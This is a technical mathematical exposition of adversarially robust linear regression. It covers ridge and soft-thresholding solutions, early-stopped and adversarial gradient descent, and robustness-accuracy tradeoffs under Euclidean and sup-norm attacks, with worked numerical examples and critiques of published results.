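Let Σ be the identity matrix and let w0 have length 1. The ridge formula then reduces to w0/(1 + λ), so the best weights are γw0 for some γ between 0 and 1. With A = 1 − γ and B = rγ,

adversarial risk = (1 − γ)² + 2crγ(1 − γ) + r²γ².

Its derivative is zero at

γ = (1 − cr)/(1 − 2cr + r²).

This value is at least 1 for r ≤ √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so the optimum there is w0 and the lowest risk is r². It reaches 0 at r = √(π/2) ≈ 1.25, and for larger r the optimum is the zero predictor, which has risk 1. Between these two budgets, the optimum is a scaled-down w0, and the lowest risk is r²(1 − c²)/(1 − 2cr + r²).

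The squared-norm surrogate, (1 − γ)² + r²γ², has its minimum at γ = 1/(1 + r²). The squared-sum surrogate is (1 − γ + rγ)². The expression inside the square is linear in γ, so the minimum is at an endpoint of the interval, γ = 1 for r below 1 and γ = 0 for r above 1.

| r | Best γ | Lowest risk | Squared-norm γ | Risk there | Squared-sum γ | Risk there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.80 | 0.328 | 1 | 0.250 |
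| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.787 | 0.55 | 0.803 | 1 | 0.810 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.899 | 0.50 | 0.899 | any | 0.899 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.967 | 0.45 | 0.982 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.311 | 0 | 1 |

At r = 1 the squared-sum surrogate equals 1 for every γ in [0, 1], so an optimiser may return any γ in that interval. At either endpoint the risk is 1.1124 times its minimum, the largest ratio the guarantee allows.

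The squared-norm surrogate, which sets λ = r², shrinks the weights too much when the budget r is below 1 and too little when it is above 1. At r = 0.5 it shrinks weights that are best left alone, and the risk comes out 31% too high. At r = 2 the weights should be zero, but the surrogate keeps them at a fifth of their unpenalized size, with the same relative loss. Over all budgets the excess risk peaks at about 34%, near r = 0.39 and again near r = 2.6, so the guaranteed factor of 1.80 is quite loose in the isotropic case. Between the thresholds the exact λ is (r² − cr)/(1 − cr), which is smaller than r² for budgets below 1 and larger for budgets above 1.

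### Why only one surrogate shrinks under weak attacks

The difference comes from the cross term, 2mAB, where m is 0 for the squared-norm surrogate, about 0.80 for the risk and 1 for the squared-sum surrogate. Scaling w0 by γ = 1 − ε, with ε small, lowers B² by about 2r²ε and raises the cross term by about 2mrε. A² rises only from 0 to ε², which is negligible. The net change is about 2rε(m − r).

Shrinking therefore lowers the objective as soon as r exceeds m. For the squared-norm surrogate, that means any positive budget, because it has no cross term to penalize the first small step. The risk itself is minimized at w0 up to r = 0.80, and the squared-sum surrogate up to r = 1. Near w = 0 the roles of A and B are reversed, and the minimum is at zero once r is at least 1/m. This threshold is 1.25 for the risk and 1 for the squared-sum surrogate, while the squared-norm surrogate never has its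 minimum at zero.

All of this depends on A being zero at w0. With label noise of standard deviation σ, A = √(ε² + σ²), which rises by only about ε²/(2σ) when w0 shrinks by a small ε. To first order the move costs nothing, and it lowers B, so all three objectives now favour some shrinkage at every positive budget. With r = 0.5, their minima are at these values of γ:

| σ | Squared-norm | Adversarial risk | Squared-sum |
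|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The squared-norm surrogate has the same minimiser at every noise level, so it shrinks the weights too much when noise is low and too little when noise is high. At σ = 1 its weights have risk 1.85, compared with 1.76 at the optimum and 1.77 for the squared-sum surrogate, which here has the noise inside the square. With noise, the two surrogates differ only in how much they shrink the weights.

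Xing and colleagues remark that the risk measured against noisy labels has similar properties when the noise is Gaussian. The optimum is still a ridge solution, but the lower threshold disappears and the upper one decreases. In the isotropic case, the upper threshold becomes 1/(c√(1 + σ²)), or about 0.89 for σ = 1. If the attacker must act before seeing the label, both thresholds return to their noiseless values.

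### Stopping gradient descent early

Gradient descent on the ordinary risk starts at w = 0 and repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the risk fastest. Written with the training time t, the number of steps multiplied by the step size, and with very short steps, the path is

w(t) = (I − exp(−tΣ))w0.

In a direction where the features have variance s, the weights at time t have reached the fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of their final value, so they converge faster in directions with higher variance. Ridge regression also shrinks the weights less in those directions, and with penalty λ = 1/t it keeps the fraction ts/(1 + ts) of that final value.

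| ts | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient descent at time t | 9.5% | 63% | 86% | 99% |
| ridge with penalty 1/t | 9.1% | 50% | 67% | 83% |

Scetbon and Dohmatob use two inequalities to turn this resemblance into a guarantee. The fraction of w0 that gradient descent has not learned, e^(−ts), is never larger than the fraction that ridge leaves out, 1/(1 + ts), so A is no larger at time t than for ridge with penalty 1/t. The fraction that gradient descent has learned is at most 1.2985 times the fraction that ridge learns, so B is at most 1.2985 times as large. Multiplying B by 1.2985 multiplies the risk by at most 1.2985², which is just under 1.6862. Since the best weights are a ridge solution with some penalty λ, stopping gradient descent at t = 1/λ gives at most 1.6862 times the lowest adversarial risk.

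So for every budget, the gradient descent path passes within that factor of the optimum. The match is exact for budgets up to r₁, where the optimum is the end of the path, and from r₂ onwards, where it is the starting point. (The main text of the paper misprints the lower threshold in one place, but the appendix has it right.) The argument also holds with Gaussian label noise, since the risk still increases with both A and B and its minimiser is still a ridge solution.

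With isotropic features, the match is exact at every budget because gradient descent moves along the straight line from 0 to w0 and passes through every γw0 on the way. At r = 1, where the best γ is one half, the right stopping time is t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The exact ridge penalty is 1, so even here the stopping time is only roughly the inverse of the penalty.

In the example with variances 4 and 1, the best stopping time is about t = 0.38, which gives weights (0.78, 0.32) and a risk of 3.48, 3% above the optimum of 3.39. Scetbon and Dohmatob report a simulation with two features in which early stopping exactly matches the optimal risk, but this does not hold in general. In the example here, the optimal weights (0.80, 0.50) would require stopping at t = 0.40 for the first feature and t = 0.69 for the second.

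Early stopping still requires choosing when to stop, and training to convergence can give a much higher adversarial risk than stopping earlier. The path ends at w0, whose risk r²‖w0‖² grows without limit as the budget r grows, while the risk of the zero weights stays fixed. For isotropic features and r = 3, training to convergence gives a risk of 9, compared with 1 for no training.

When variances are very unequal, the order in which gradient descent learns the directions matters a great deal. Scetbon and Dohmatob compare gradient descent with rescaling w0 by a common factor, for features whose variances fall off as a power of their rank. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features, the j-th with variance 1/j², all generating weights are 1, and r = 0.01. The best common factor is 1, which gives an adversarial risk of 1. The minimum of the squared-norm surrogate is 0.0156, so the lowest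 adversarial risk is at most 1.80 times that, about 0.028. Some stopping time achieves a risk of at most 0.047. Gradient descent does this by learning the weights of roughly the first hundred features and leaving most of the others near zero. The remaining features contribute almost nothing to the prediction, but their weights make up nearly all of the length of w0.

### When the attacker moves some features more easily

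The path of gradient descent depends on Σ and w0 but not on the attack. Early stopping suits Euclidean attacks because, like ridge regression, it underfits the low-variance directions most. For another attack norm, the features that should be underfit may differ.

Scetbon and Dohmatob show how badly this can go with two independent features of variance 1. They measure perturbations by √(δᵀMδ), where M is diagonal with entries 1/k and k, and they set w0 = (1/√k, 1). With k = 100 and r = 1, the attacker can move the first feature by up to 10 but the second by only 0.1. The generating weights are (0.1, 1), so attacking the first feature alone can shift the prediction by 1, and attacking the second alone can shift it by 0.1. The first feature accounts for 1% of the label's variance but nearly all of the vulnerability.

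A robust predictor should drop the first feature. The weights (0, 1) have A = 0.1 and B = 0.1, and their adversarial risk is about 0.036. Gradient descent never comes near them, because with equal variances it fits both weights at the same rate, so every point on its path is a multiple of the generating weights (0.1, 1). The lowest risk on the path is about 0.91, reached at half the generating weights, which is about 25 times the risk of (0, 1).

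For any fixed positive budget r, the ratio of the best risk on the path to the risk of (0, 1) tends to infinity as k grows. At r = 1, the best risk on the path tends to 0.899, whereas the risk of (0, 1) is about 3.6/k.

### Rescaling the features, and where that stops working

Changing the coordinates of the features before running gradient descent fixes this. Let z = M^(1/2)x. A perturbation δ of x becomes M^(1/2)δ, whose Euclidean length is √(δᵀMδ), so the attack is Euclidean in the new coordinates. If we run gradient descent on z and convert the weights back to the original coordinates, the resulting path contains a point within 1.6862 of optimal, for every matrix M and every budget.

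When M is diagonal, this is equivalent to using a separate learning rate for each feature in the original units, with higher rates for features that are hard to attack. In the example, z is (0.1x₁, 10x₂), with variances 0.01 and 100. By t = 0.05, the second weight has reached 0.993, while the first is still about 0.00005. The adversarial risk at that time is 0.0358, compared with a minimum of 0.0356 over all weights.

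If the attack norm is not a weighted Euclidean norm, no rescaling makes the attack exactly Euclidean. Scetbon and Dohmatob bound the effect of this mismatch using the ratio of the Euclidean length of the rescaled weights to the dual norm of the original weights. They define κ as the largest value of this ratio divided by the smallest, and some point on the rescaled path is then within a factor of 1.6862κ² of optimal. For a weighted Euclidean norm and the matching rescaling, κ = 1. For a sup-norm attack, κ² is at least the number of features d under any linear rescaling, so the bound is nearly useless when there are many features. Scetbon and Dohmatob note that even when a good rescaling exists, finding the one with the smallest κ is hard in general.

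Scetbon and Dohmatob's strongest positive result beyond weighted Euclidean norms covers uncorrelated features and any ℓp attack. In this setting, some rescaling brings gradient descent to within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum, or arbitrarily close to that factor. The proof starts from the weights that minimise the squared-sum surrogate. When features are uncorrelated, each of these weights is either zero or has the same sign as the corresponding generating weight, and is never larger in magnitude. One can therefore choose a learning rate for each feature so that all the weights reach their desired values at the same time t. But choosing these rates requires already knowing the desired weights, which makes gradient descent unnecessary. In their experiments, they find the robust weights by grid search and then derive the rescaling from them.

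Whitening, which removes correlations and gives every feature variance 1, is a rescaling that does not require knowing the answer. Gradient descent then moves in a straight line from 0 to the generating weights w0, so stopping early can only shrink all the weights by the same factor. For sup-norm attacks on isotropic features, the best point on that line is within a factor of 1.1124·d‖w0‖²/‖w0‖₁² of optimal, where ‖w0‖₁ is the sum of the absolute generating weights. This factor is 1.1124 when the generating weights are all equal in size, but the bound is weak when a few of them dominate.

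### Stochastic gradient descent on attacked samples

All these methods minimise the ordinary risk and rely on being stopped before they reach its minimum. Adversarial training includes the attack in the loss, so the robust weights are the minimiser. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, describes how stochastic gradient descent behaves on this loss for Euclidean attacks. Each step draws one previously unused sample, shifts it by the worst permitted perturbation, and moves the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the shifted sample.

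The description becomes exact as the number of features d and the number of steps grow in proportion. The randomness of individual runs then averages out, and quantities such as the adversarial risk follow a deterministic curve that can be computed by solving a system of differential equations. The framework requires Gaussian features, or a mixture of two Gaussian classes whose covariance matrices share their principal directions. The variances, the learning rate and the lengths of the generating and starting weights must stay bounded as d grows. The starting weights also cannot be zero, because the length of w is not differentiable there. For squared loss, Sabelli works with a single Gaussian class centred at zero.

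In that case the average step is proportional to

−η(1 + cB/A)·[Σ(w − w0) + λw], with λ = r²(1 + cA/B)/(1 + cB/A),

where η is the learning rate and A includes any label noise. The second formula is the implicit equation of Xing and colleagues again, but evaluated at the current weights. Adversarial training thus acts like ridge regression whose learning rate and penalty change as training proceeds, and both depend only on the budget and the ratio of ‖w‖ to A.

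For isotropic features, no noise and r = 0.5, the effective learning rate is 1.04η and the effective penalty is 3.7 at w = 0.1w0. At w = 0.9w0 they are 4.6η and 0.064. As the weights grow and the error shrinks, the learning rate rises and the penalty falls almost to zero. The explicit value r² = 0.25 lies between the two penalties. Sabelli also shows that ordinary ridge training with the same varying learning rate and penalty follows nearly the same curve, with a gap of order r² over a fixed training time, as long as the error and the weights stay away from zero and infinity.

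Individual steps vary more around their average when the adversarial risk at the current weights is higher. In ordinary least squares without label noise, every sample has zero loss at w0, so the steps shrink to zero there, and any constant learning rate below a fixed threshold brings the weights steadily closer. Under attack, samples still have positive loss at the robust optimum, so a step taken from there moves the weights away from it. Sabelli concludes that no constant learning rate guarantees that the weights steadily approach the robust optimum.

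The analysis includes two adaptive learning-rate schedules. The Polyak step size reduces the distance to the robust optimum as much as possible at each step, and exact line search does the same for the adversarial risk. Both require population quantities that are unknown in practice, so they serve as benchmarks. If the variances are very unequal and the remaining error is mostly in low-variance directions, line search takes much shorter steps than the Polyak rule. A large attack budget narrows this gap, because a heavy penalty acts equally in all directions.

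The result for the end of training with a constant learning rate assumes that the ratio of ‖w‖ to A converges. Sabelli proves that the ratio stays between two positive bounds, but only simulations support its convergence. If it does converge, and the budget is not extremely large, the component of the weights in each principal direction tends to its value in a ridge solution with λ equal to the final effective penalty. Small random fluctuations in the many directions add up and keep the standard risk above that of the ridge solution.

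As the learning rate tends to zero, the final penalty tends to the exact one and recovers both thresholds of Xing and colleagues. At any positive learning rate, the final penalty is positive, so stochastic gradient descent shrinks the weights somewhat even when the budget is below r₁ and w0 is the best choice.

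## Sup-norm attacks, where small weights add up

Under a sup-norm attack, B is r times the sum of the absolute weights. We assume Gaussian features and noiseless labels unless stated otherwise.

Suppose the features are independent with variance 1, and compare a label generated by one weight of 1 with a label generated by a hundred weights of 0.1. Both labels have variance 1, and both weight vectors have Euclidean length 1, so a Euclidean attack damages them equally. But the absolute weights sum to 1 in the first case and 10 in the second, so a sup-norm attack with r = 0.1 gives the generating weights an adversarial risk of 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second.

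In general, dropping an uncorrelated feature with variance s and generating weight a raises A² by sa² and lowers B by r|a|. If a is ten times smaller, the loss of accuracy is a hundred times smaller, but the gain in robustness is only ten times smaller. Many small weights can therefore add a lot to B while improving accuracy only slightly. B can keep growing as features are added, which is one way large models become brittle.

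### Why a common factor is the wrong response

For Euclidean attacks on isotropic features, the best weights are the generating weights multiplied by a common factor. This is because the accuracy a weight contributes and the exposure it creates both depend on its square, so every feature contributes the same accuracy relative to its exposure. Under a sup-norm attack, large weights contribute more accuracy relative to their exposure than small ones do, and multiplying all the weights by a common factor does not account for this difference.

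In an example with r = 0.2 and independent features of variance 1, one generating weight is 1 and a hundred are 0.05. The small weights account for a fifth of the label's variance but five sixths of B.

| Weights | A² | B² | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| generating weights | 0 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| zero | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| best common factor, 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| large weight only | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

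The best common factor barely improves on predicting zero, whereas dropping the small weights cuts the risk by almost two thirds.

Scetbon and Dohmatob use the same structure to prove that scaling all the generating weights by a common factor can be arbitrarily bad. They take d independent features of variance 1, with generating weights slightly above 1 on √d of them and 1/(d^(1/4)·log d) on the rest. The budget r equals the smaller weight. Setting the large weights to 1 and the others to 0 makes A and B both equal to d^(1/4)/log d, so the squared-sum surrogate is 4√d/(log d)². For large enough d, no multiple of the generating weights brings the surrogate much below √d, so the ratio of the best scaled predictor's surrogate to this one grows like (log d)²/4.

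The growth appears only when d is very large. Even with a million features, rescaling the generating weights cannot lower their adversarial risk, and that risk is only about three times that of the large weights alone.

### Soft-thresholding

Soft-thresholding moves a number towards zero by a fixed amount τ, and sets it to zero if it is no larger than τ in absolute value:

ST(a; τ) = sign(a)·max(|a| − τ, 0).

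With τ = 0.5, the vector (2, −0.8, 0.3) becomes (1.5, −0.3, 0).

For uncorrelated features, this operation gives the weights that minimise the squared-sum surrogate. Let sⱼ be the variance of feature j. As before, it is enough to minimise

A + B = √(Σⱼ sⱼ(wⱼ − w0ⱼ)²) + r·Σⱼ|wⱼ|,

where Σⱼ denotes a sum over the features. If A > 0 and wⱼ is not zero, the derivative with respect to wⱼ is

sⱼ(wⱼ − w0ⱼ)/A + r·sign(wⱼ).

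Setting this to zero gives wⱼ = w0ⱼ − sign(wⱼ)·rA/sⱼ. When |w0ⱼ| is at most rA/sⱼ, no nonzero wⱼ can satisfy the equation, and the minimum is at wⱼ = 0. Both cases together give

wⱼ = ST(w0ⱼ; rA/sⱼ).

A in the threshold is the error of the solution itself, so one still has to find A, but it is a single number however many features there are. If the minimiser is w0, then A = 0 and the threshold is zero.

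The threshold is inversely proportional to the variance, for the same reason that ridge regression shrinks the low-variance directions most. The following example has r = 0.63, for which rA comes out at 0.50:

| Feature | Variance | Generating weight | Threshold | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The second feature drops out even though its generating weight is larger in size than that of the third.

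Scetbon and Dohmatob proved this result, using t for the unknown A. They search for t between 0 and the largest value of sⱼ|w0ⱼ|, but the upper end should be that value divided by r, because the weights do not all reach zero until that point. They also describe strong weights as "boosted", but the formula reduces every nonzero weight by its threshold.

The same calculation works for the other two objectives. With c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, the thresholds are as follows:

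| Objective | Threshold for feature j |
|---|---|
| squared-norm surrogate | rB/sⱼ |
| adversarial risk | (rA/sⱼ)·(B + cA)/(A + cB) |
| squared-sum surrogate | rA/sⱼ |

Dohmatob and Scetbon derive the version for the squared-norm surrogate, although their final formula omits a division by the variance. All three minimisers have the form ST(w0ⱼ; τ/sⱼ) and differ only in τ. Soft-thresholding therefore gives the exact robust optimum for uncorrelated Gaussian features. One can find it by trying different values of τ and computing the adversarial risk for each. Label noise changes only τ, because it enters the formulas through A.

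The lasso, a standard regression method that penalises the sum of absolute weights, also sets some weights to zero. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* notes that adversarial training against sup-norm attacks produces sparse weights too, and *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) compares the two methods.

### Weights that fall off as 1/k

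Dohmatob and Scetbon give an example in which small weights cause almost all of the vulnerability. The features are independent with variance 1, and the k-th generating weight is 1/k. The squared weights add up to at most π²/6 ≈ 1.645, so the label's variance stays bounded however many features there are, and most of the signal comes from the first few. The weights themselves add up to about ln d + 0.58 for d features, which grows without limit, and when d is large most of that sum comes from the many small weights.

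Suppose we keep the first m weights and set the rest to zero. The squares of the dropped weights add up to about 1/m, so A ≈ 1/√m, and the kept weights give B ≈ r·ln m. Take m = 1/r², which requires r to be at least 1/√d. Then

A ≈ r and B ≈ r·ln(1/r²) = 2r·ln(1/r).

For small r, B is much larger than A, and the adversarial risk is about 4r²·ln²(1/r). It therefore tends to zero with r at a rate that doesn't depend on d.

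To prove that no other weights achieve a lower order of magnitude, we need a lower bound that holds for every w. Scetbon and Dohmatob provide one that is simple for isotropic features. Let z be any vector of Euclidean length at most 1 whose entries are all at most r in absolute value. Then

zᵀw0 = zᵀ(w0 − w) + zᵀw ≤ A + B.

The first product is at most the length of w0 − w, which is A, and the second is at most r times the sum of the absolute weights, which is B. Let z equal r in its first 1/r² entries and zero elsewhere, so its length is 1. Then zᵀw0 ≈ 2r·ln(1/r), so (A + B)² is at least about 4r²·ln²(1/r) for every w. Since the squared-sum surrogate is at most 1.1124 times the risk, the lowest adversarial risk is of order r²·log²(1/r). Dohmatob and Scetbon instead obtain this order using a result from distribution testing.

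The example has a million features, and r = 0.07 lets the attacker move each one by 7% of its standard deviation. The generating weights sum to 14.39, so B is 1.007. Since 1/r² is about 204, the truncated predictor keeps 204 weights.

| Weights | Nonzero weights | A² | B² | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| generating weights | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1.015 | 1.015 |
| first 204 only | 204 | 0.005 | 0.170 | 0.221 |
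| squared-norm minimiser | 56 | 0.035 | 0.064 | 0.175 |
| squared-sum minimiser | 102 | 0.020 | 0.087 | 0.172 |
| exact optimum | 88 | 0.022 | 0.081 | 0.172 |
| zero | 0 | 1.645 | 0 | 1.645 |

Dropping 999,796 weights removes 0.3% of the label's variance from the prediction and cuts the adversarial risk by almost four fifths. Soft-thresholding lowers the risk further because it also shrinks the weights it keeps. The minimisers of the two surrogates keep different numbers of features but have nearly the same risk, and both are close to the optimum.

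Scaling the generating weights by a common factor slightly below 1 raises the cross term by more than it lowers B², and the best factor between 0 and 1 is exactly 1. Uniform shrinkage therefore cannot bring the risk below 1.015, about six times the optimum.

The generating weights are optimal for attacks weaker than about 0.80/√d, which is 0.0008 with a million features. This follows from the same comparison of small steps that gave r₁ for Euclidean attacks, except that a step of length h can now change the sum of the absolute weights by up to √d·h.

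Dohmatob and Scetbon let r shrink like 1/log d as the number of features d grows. The risk of the generating weights then stays near 1 while the lowest possible risk tends to zero. The attack is small compared with a typical input, whose largest feature grows like √(2·ln d). But convergence is slow. If we choose r so that the generating weights have risk 1, keeping only the first 1/r² weights gives a risk of 0.52 for a thousand features, 0.22 for a million and 0.08 for a trillion.

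### Equal weights on a few features

Dohmatob and Scetbon's sparse example has d independent features of variance 1/d, and s of the generating weights equal 1 while the rest equal 0. In the published table, the threshold and penalty for Euclidean attacks omit a factor that depends on d, apparently because they come from the case of variance 1. Deriving the sup-norm result directly is easier.

Soft-thresholding leaves the zero weights at zero and reduces the s equal weights by the same amount, so the best weights are γw0 for some γ between 0 and 1. Then

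A = (1 − γ)·√(s/d) and B = γrs.

At γ = 1, the risk is r²s². At γ = 0, it is s/d, the whole variance of the label. Define ρ as rs divided by √(s/d), which simplifies to r√(sd). Dividing the risk by s/d gives

(1 − γ)² + 2cργ(1 − γ) + ρ²γ².

This is the formula for Euclidean attacks on isotropic features, with ρ in place of r, so the earlier solution carries over. The generating weights are optimal for ρ up to 0.80, and zero is optimal from ρ = 1.25 onwards. The better of the two is within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum at every budget. The lowest adversarial risk is therefore of order

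min(r²s², s/d),

and the change between the two regimes occurs near r = 1/√(sd).

Dohmatob and Scetbon take r to be of order 1/s. The generating weights have risk 1 at r = 1/s. They require s to be much larger than √(d/log d), so r is small compared with the largest feature of a typical input, which is of order √(log d/d). They state that the lowest adversarial risk then tends to zero, and in the harmonic example they describe this same pattern as robustness being achievable.

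But at r = 1/s, ρ equals √(d/s), which is at least 1.25 whenever s is less than about 64% of d, and the robust optimum is then the zero predictor. Its risk equals the label's variance, s/d, so even when the risk tends to zero, the predictor explains none of the variance. If s is a fixed fraction of d, the lowest risk doesn't tend to zero, so the theorem also needs the condition s/d → 0, which its proof uses but its statement omits.

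The example shows that the generating weights can be much worse than ignoring the input, but it doesn't show that a useful robust predictor exists. When r is small enough for a useful predictor to be near-optimal, the generating weights are near-optimal too. The harmonic example is much better evidence that such a predictor can exist. With a million features and r = 0.07, the optimal predictor has about a tenth of the risk of always predicting zero and still explains more than 98% of the label's variance.

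### The simulations with 400 features

Dohmatob and Scetbon check both examples numerically with 400 features. In one experiment, they plot the adversarial risk of the generating weights and the lowest possible risk against the budget r. They test the harmonic weights and the sparse weights with s = 20 under sup-norm attacks, and equal weights on all 400 features, each with variance 1/400, under Euclidean attacks. In each case, the two curves separate as the budget grows, and the risk of the generating weights is well above the lowest possible risk.

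By the formulas above, the generating weights in the sup-norm plot with s = 20 and no label noise are optimal up to r ≈ 0.009. From r ≈ 0.014 onwards, the optimum is the zero predictor, with risk 0.05, while the risk of the generating weights keeps rising as 400r². The gap in that plot is therefore between the generating weights and a predictor that ignores the input. In the plot with harmonic weights, a useful robust predictor exists. At r = 0.15, the optimum has risk 0.44, compared with 0.97 for the generating weights and 1.64 for predicting zero, but with only 400 features this improves on the generating weights by a factor of only 2.2.

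A second experiment tests weights fitted to data from the sparse example, with s equal to 10, 20 or 400. For sample sizes from 400 to 10,000, Dohmatob and Scetbon fit ordinary least squares to five simulated data sets and compute the adversarial risk of the fitted weights. They set r to 1/s for sup-norm attacks and 1/√s for Euclidean ones. With either choice, the generating weights have risk 1 and ρ is √(400/s), so without label noise the risks below apply to both attacks.

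| s | Sup-norm r | Euclidean r | Generating weights | Zero | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

As the sample grows, the least-squares weights approach the generating weights, and their adversarial risk approaches that of the generating weights. More data makes the fitted predictor more accurate, but with s = 10 its adversarial risk still ends up 40 times that of a predictor that always outputs zero. With s = 400, there is little to gain from any choice of weights.

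Dohmatob and Scetbon report that the curves match their theorems. They compute the adversarial risks of the generating and fitted weights from the Gaussian formula rather than by attacking simulated inputs. The match therefore tests their approximations but not the assumption that the features are Gaussian.

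## How much accuracy robustness costs

In the sup-norm example with a million features, the robust optimum gives up less than 2% of the label's variance and cuts the adversarial risk to about a sixth. To compare such prices across problems, let V = w0ᵀΣw0 be the variance of the noiseless label, and let a² = (w − w0)ᵀΣ(w − w0) be the excess standard risk of w, as before. A predictor is ε-accurate if

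a² ≤ ε²V.

With ε = 0.1, for example, the predictor may miss up to 1% of the signal. Only predictors equivalent to w0 satisfy the limit at ε = 0, while the zero weights also satisfy it at ε = 1. The question is how low the adversarial risk can go among ε-accurate predictors. Values of ε above 1 need not be considered, because a predictor with a² > V has a higher standard risk than the zero weights, whose predictions no attack can change.

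### The exact frontier for isotropic features

In *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, Javanmard and colleagues calculated exactly how much accuracy a linear model must give up for robustness to Euclidean attacks when the features are isotropic Gaussian and the labels are noisy. Standard and adversarial risk are both convex in w, so minimising their weighted sum for every choice of weighting traces the whole frontier between them.

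Every point on this frontier is a scaled-down copy of w0. The standard risk depends only on the distance from w to w0, and how far an attacker can move the prediction depends only on the length of w. For a given distance from w0, the shortest vector lies on the segment between w0 and zero. An ε-accurate predictor on the frontier is therefore (1 − ε)w0, up to the point where further shrinking stops lowering the adversarial risk.

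In their plotted example, the signal and the noise have equal variance, which we can set to 1, and r = 0.5. The formula for Gaussian data then gives these points:

| ε | Weights | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | w0 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.9w0 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.2 | 0.8w0 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.7w0 | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| 0.48 | 0.52w0 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

The first small departures from w0 gain by far the most robustness per unit of accuracy lost. Shrinking w0 by 10% adds 0.01 to the standard risk and removes 0.11 from the adversarial risk, whereas going from 0.7w0 to 0.52w0 adds 0.14 and removes only 0.04. Near w0, the loss of accuracy grows with ε², but the gain in robustness grows with ε.

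Without the noise, w0 minimises both risks whenever r is at most 0.80, so the frontier is a single point and robustness requires no loss of accuracy.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the attacker finding the worst perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies the same regression setting under probabilistic robustness, which tolerates failures on a small fixed fraction of the perturbations within the budget. The gap between the probabilistically robust risk and the standard risk vanishes as the number of features d grows, but the gap for worst-case attacks does not. A random perturbation of length r typically moves the prediction by only about r‖w‖/√d, while the worst one moves it by r‖w‖.

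### Reaching the frontier with finite data

Computing the frontier requires knowing w0. Javanmard and colleagues also study weights learned by adversarial training on n samples. They hold the test budget at 0.5 and vary the training budget, which gives a second curve of standard and adversarial risks for each ratio n/d.

To calculate these curves, they let n and d grow in proportion and simplify the training problem in stages:

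1. They replace the inner search for attacks with the closed form for the worst error at a point.
2. They rewrite training as a minimax problem in which the random data matrix appears only linearly.
3. A result called the convex Gaussian minimax theorem lets them replace this matrix with two random vectors and still obtain the correct limits.
4. This leaves an optimisation over five numbers. Its solution gives the distance of the trained weights from w0 and their length, which determine both risks.

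As n/d grows, the curve for adversarial training approaches the exact frontier. With unlimited data, training under a budget r′ gives the robust optimum for r′, which is again a scaled-down w0. Raising r′ from 0 to 0.5 moves the weights from w0 to 0.52w0, so each point on the frontier matches a training budget no larger than the test budget. Simulations with 1,000 features closely match the predicted curves.

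With little data, the standard and adversarial risks need not conflict. When there are fewer samples (n) than features (d), a small or moderate training budget lowers the standard risk, most steeply when n is close to d. The benefit persists when n is somewhat larger than d but weakens as n/d grows. At ten samples per feature, the standard risk barely changes at small training budgets and rises at larger ones. Averages over 100 simulated data sets show the same pattern.

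The estimation error of ordinary least squares explains much of this. In this example, ordinary least squares has a standard risk of n/(n − d), which is 2 with two samples per feature, no better than predicting zero. Shrinking the weights removes some of that estimation error. With ten samples per feature, the standard risk is 1.11, close to the minimum of 1, so shrinking can reduce it only slightly.

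### Any attack norm and any covariance matrix

Dohmatob and Scetbon answer the constrained question for general norms and covariance matrices by replacing the adversarial risk with the squared-norm surrogate. Let w(λ) be the weights that minimise

(w − w0)ᵀΣ(w − w0) + λ‖w‖∗²,

and let a(λ)² be their excess standard risk. As λ rises from 0 to r², these weights trace a path from w0 to the minimiser of the surrogate, and a(λ)² rises from 0. For a strict enough accuracy limit, some λ on the path satisfies a(λ)² = ε²V.

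A Lagrangian argument shows that w(λ) is the right choice. As before, N(w) is the surrogate, here written σ² + a² + r²‖w‖∗².

1. Choose a positive λ no larger than r², and define t ≥ 0 by r² = (1 + t)λ.
2. Add t·a² to the surrogate. The sum is σ² + (1 + t)(a² + λ‖w‖∗²), which w(λ) minimises by definition.
3. For any w, therefore, N(w(λ)) + t·a(λ)² ≤ N(w) + t·a².
4. If w is at least as accurate as w(λ), then a² ≤ a(λ)², and hence N(w(λ)) ≤ N(w).

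So no predictor that is at least as accurate as w(λ) has a lower surrogate value. Here t is the weight on excess standard risk. Because the surrogate is within a constant factor of the adversarial risk, the adversarial risk of w(λ) is also within a constant factor of the lowest among ε-accurate predictors.

At λ = r² the price is zero, and w(r²) minimises the surrogate over all weights. The corresponding accuracy level is

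ε_free = a(r²)/√V.

Dohmatob and Scetbon call ε_free the "free lunch" threshold. If ε is at least ε_free, then w(r²) is ε-accurate, so requiring ε-accuracy raises the lowest adversarial risk by at most the constant factor.

With Gaussian features, the path is better than their theorem guarantees. The adversarial risk then depends on w only through a and ‖w‖∗, and it increases with both. When the accuracy limit binds, the best predictor has a² = ε²V, and w(λ) has the smallest dual norm among predictors with that accuracy, so it is exactly optimal for every attack norm. The approximation affects only where to stop along the path.

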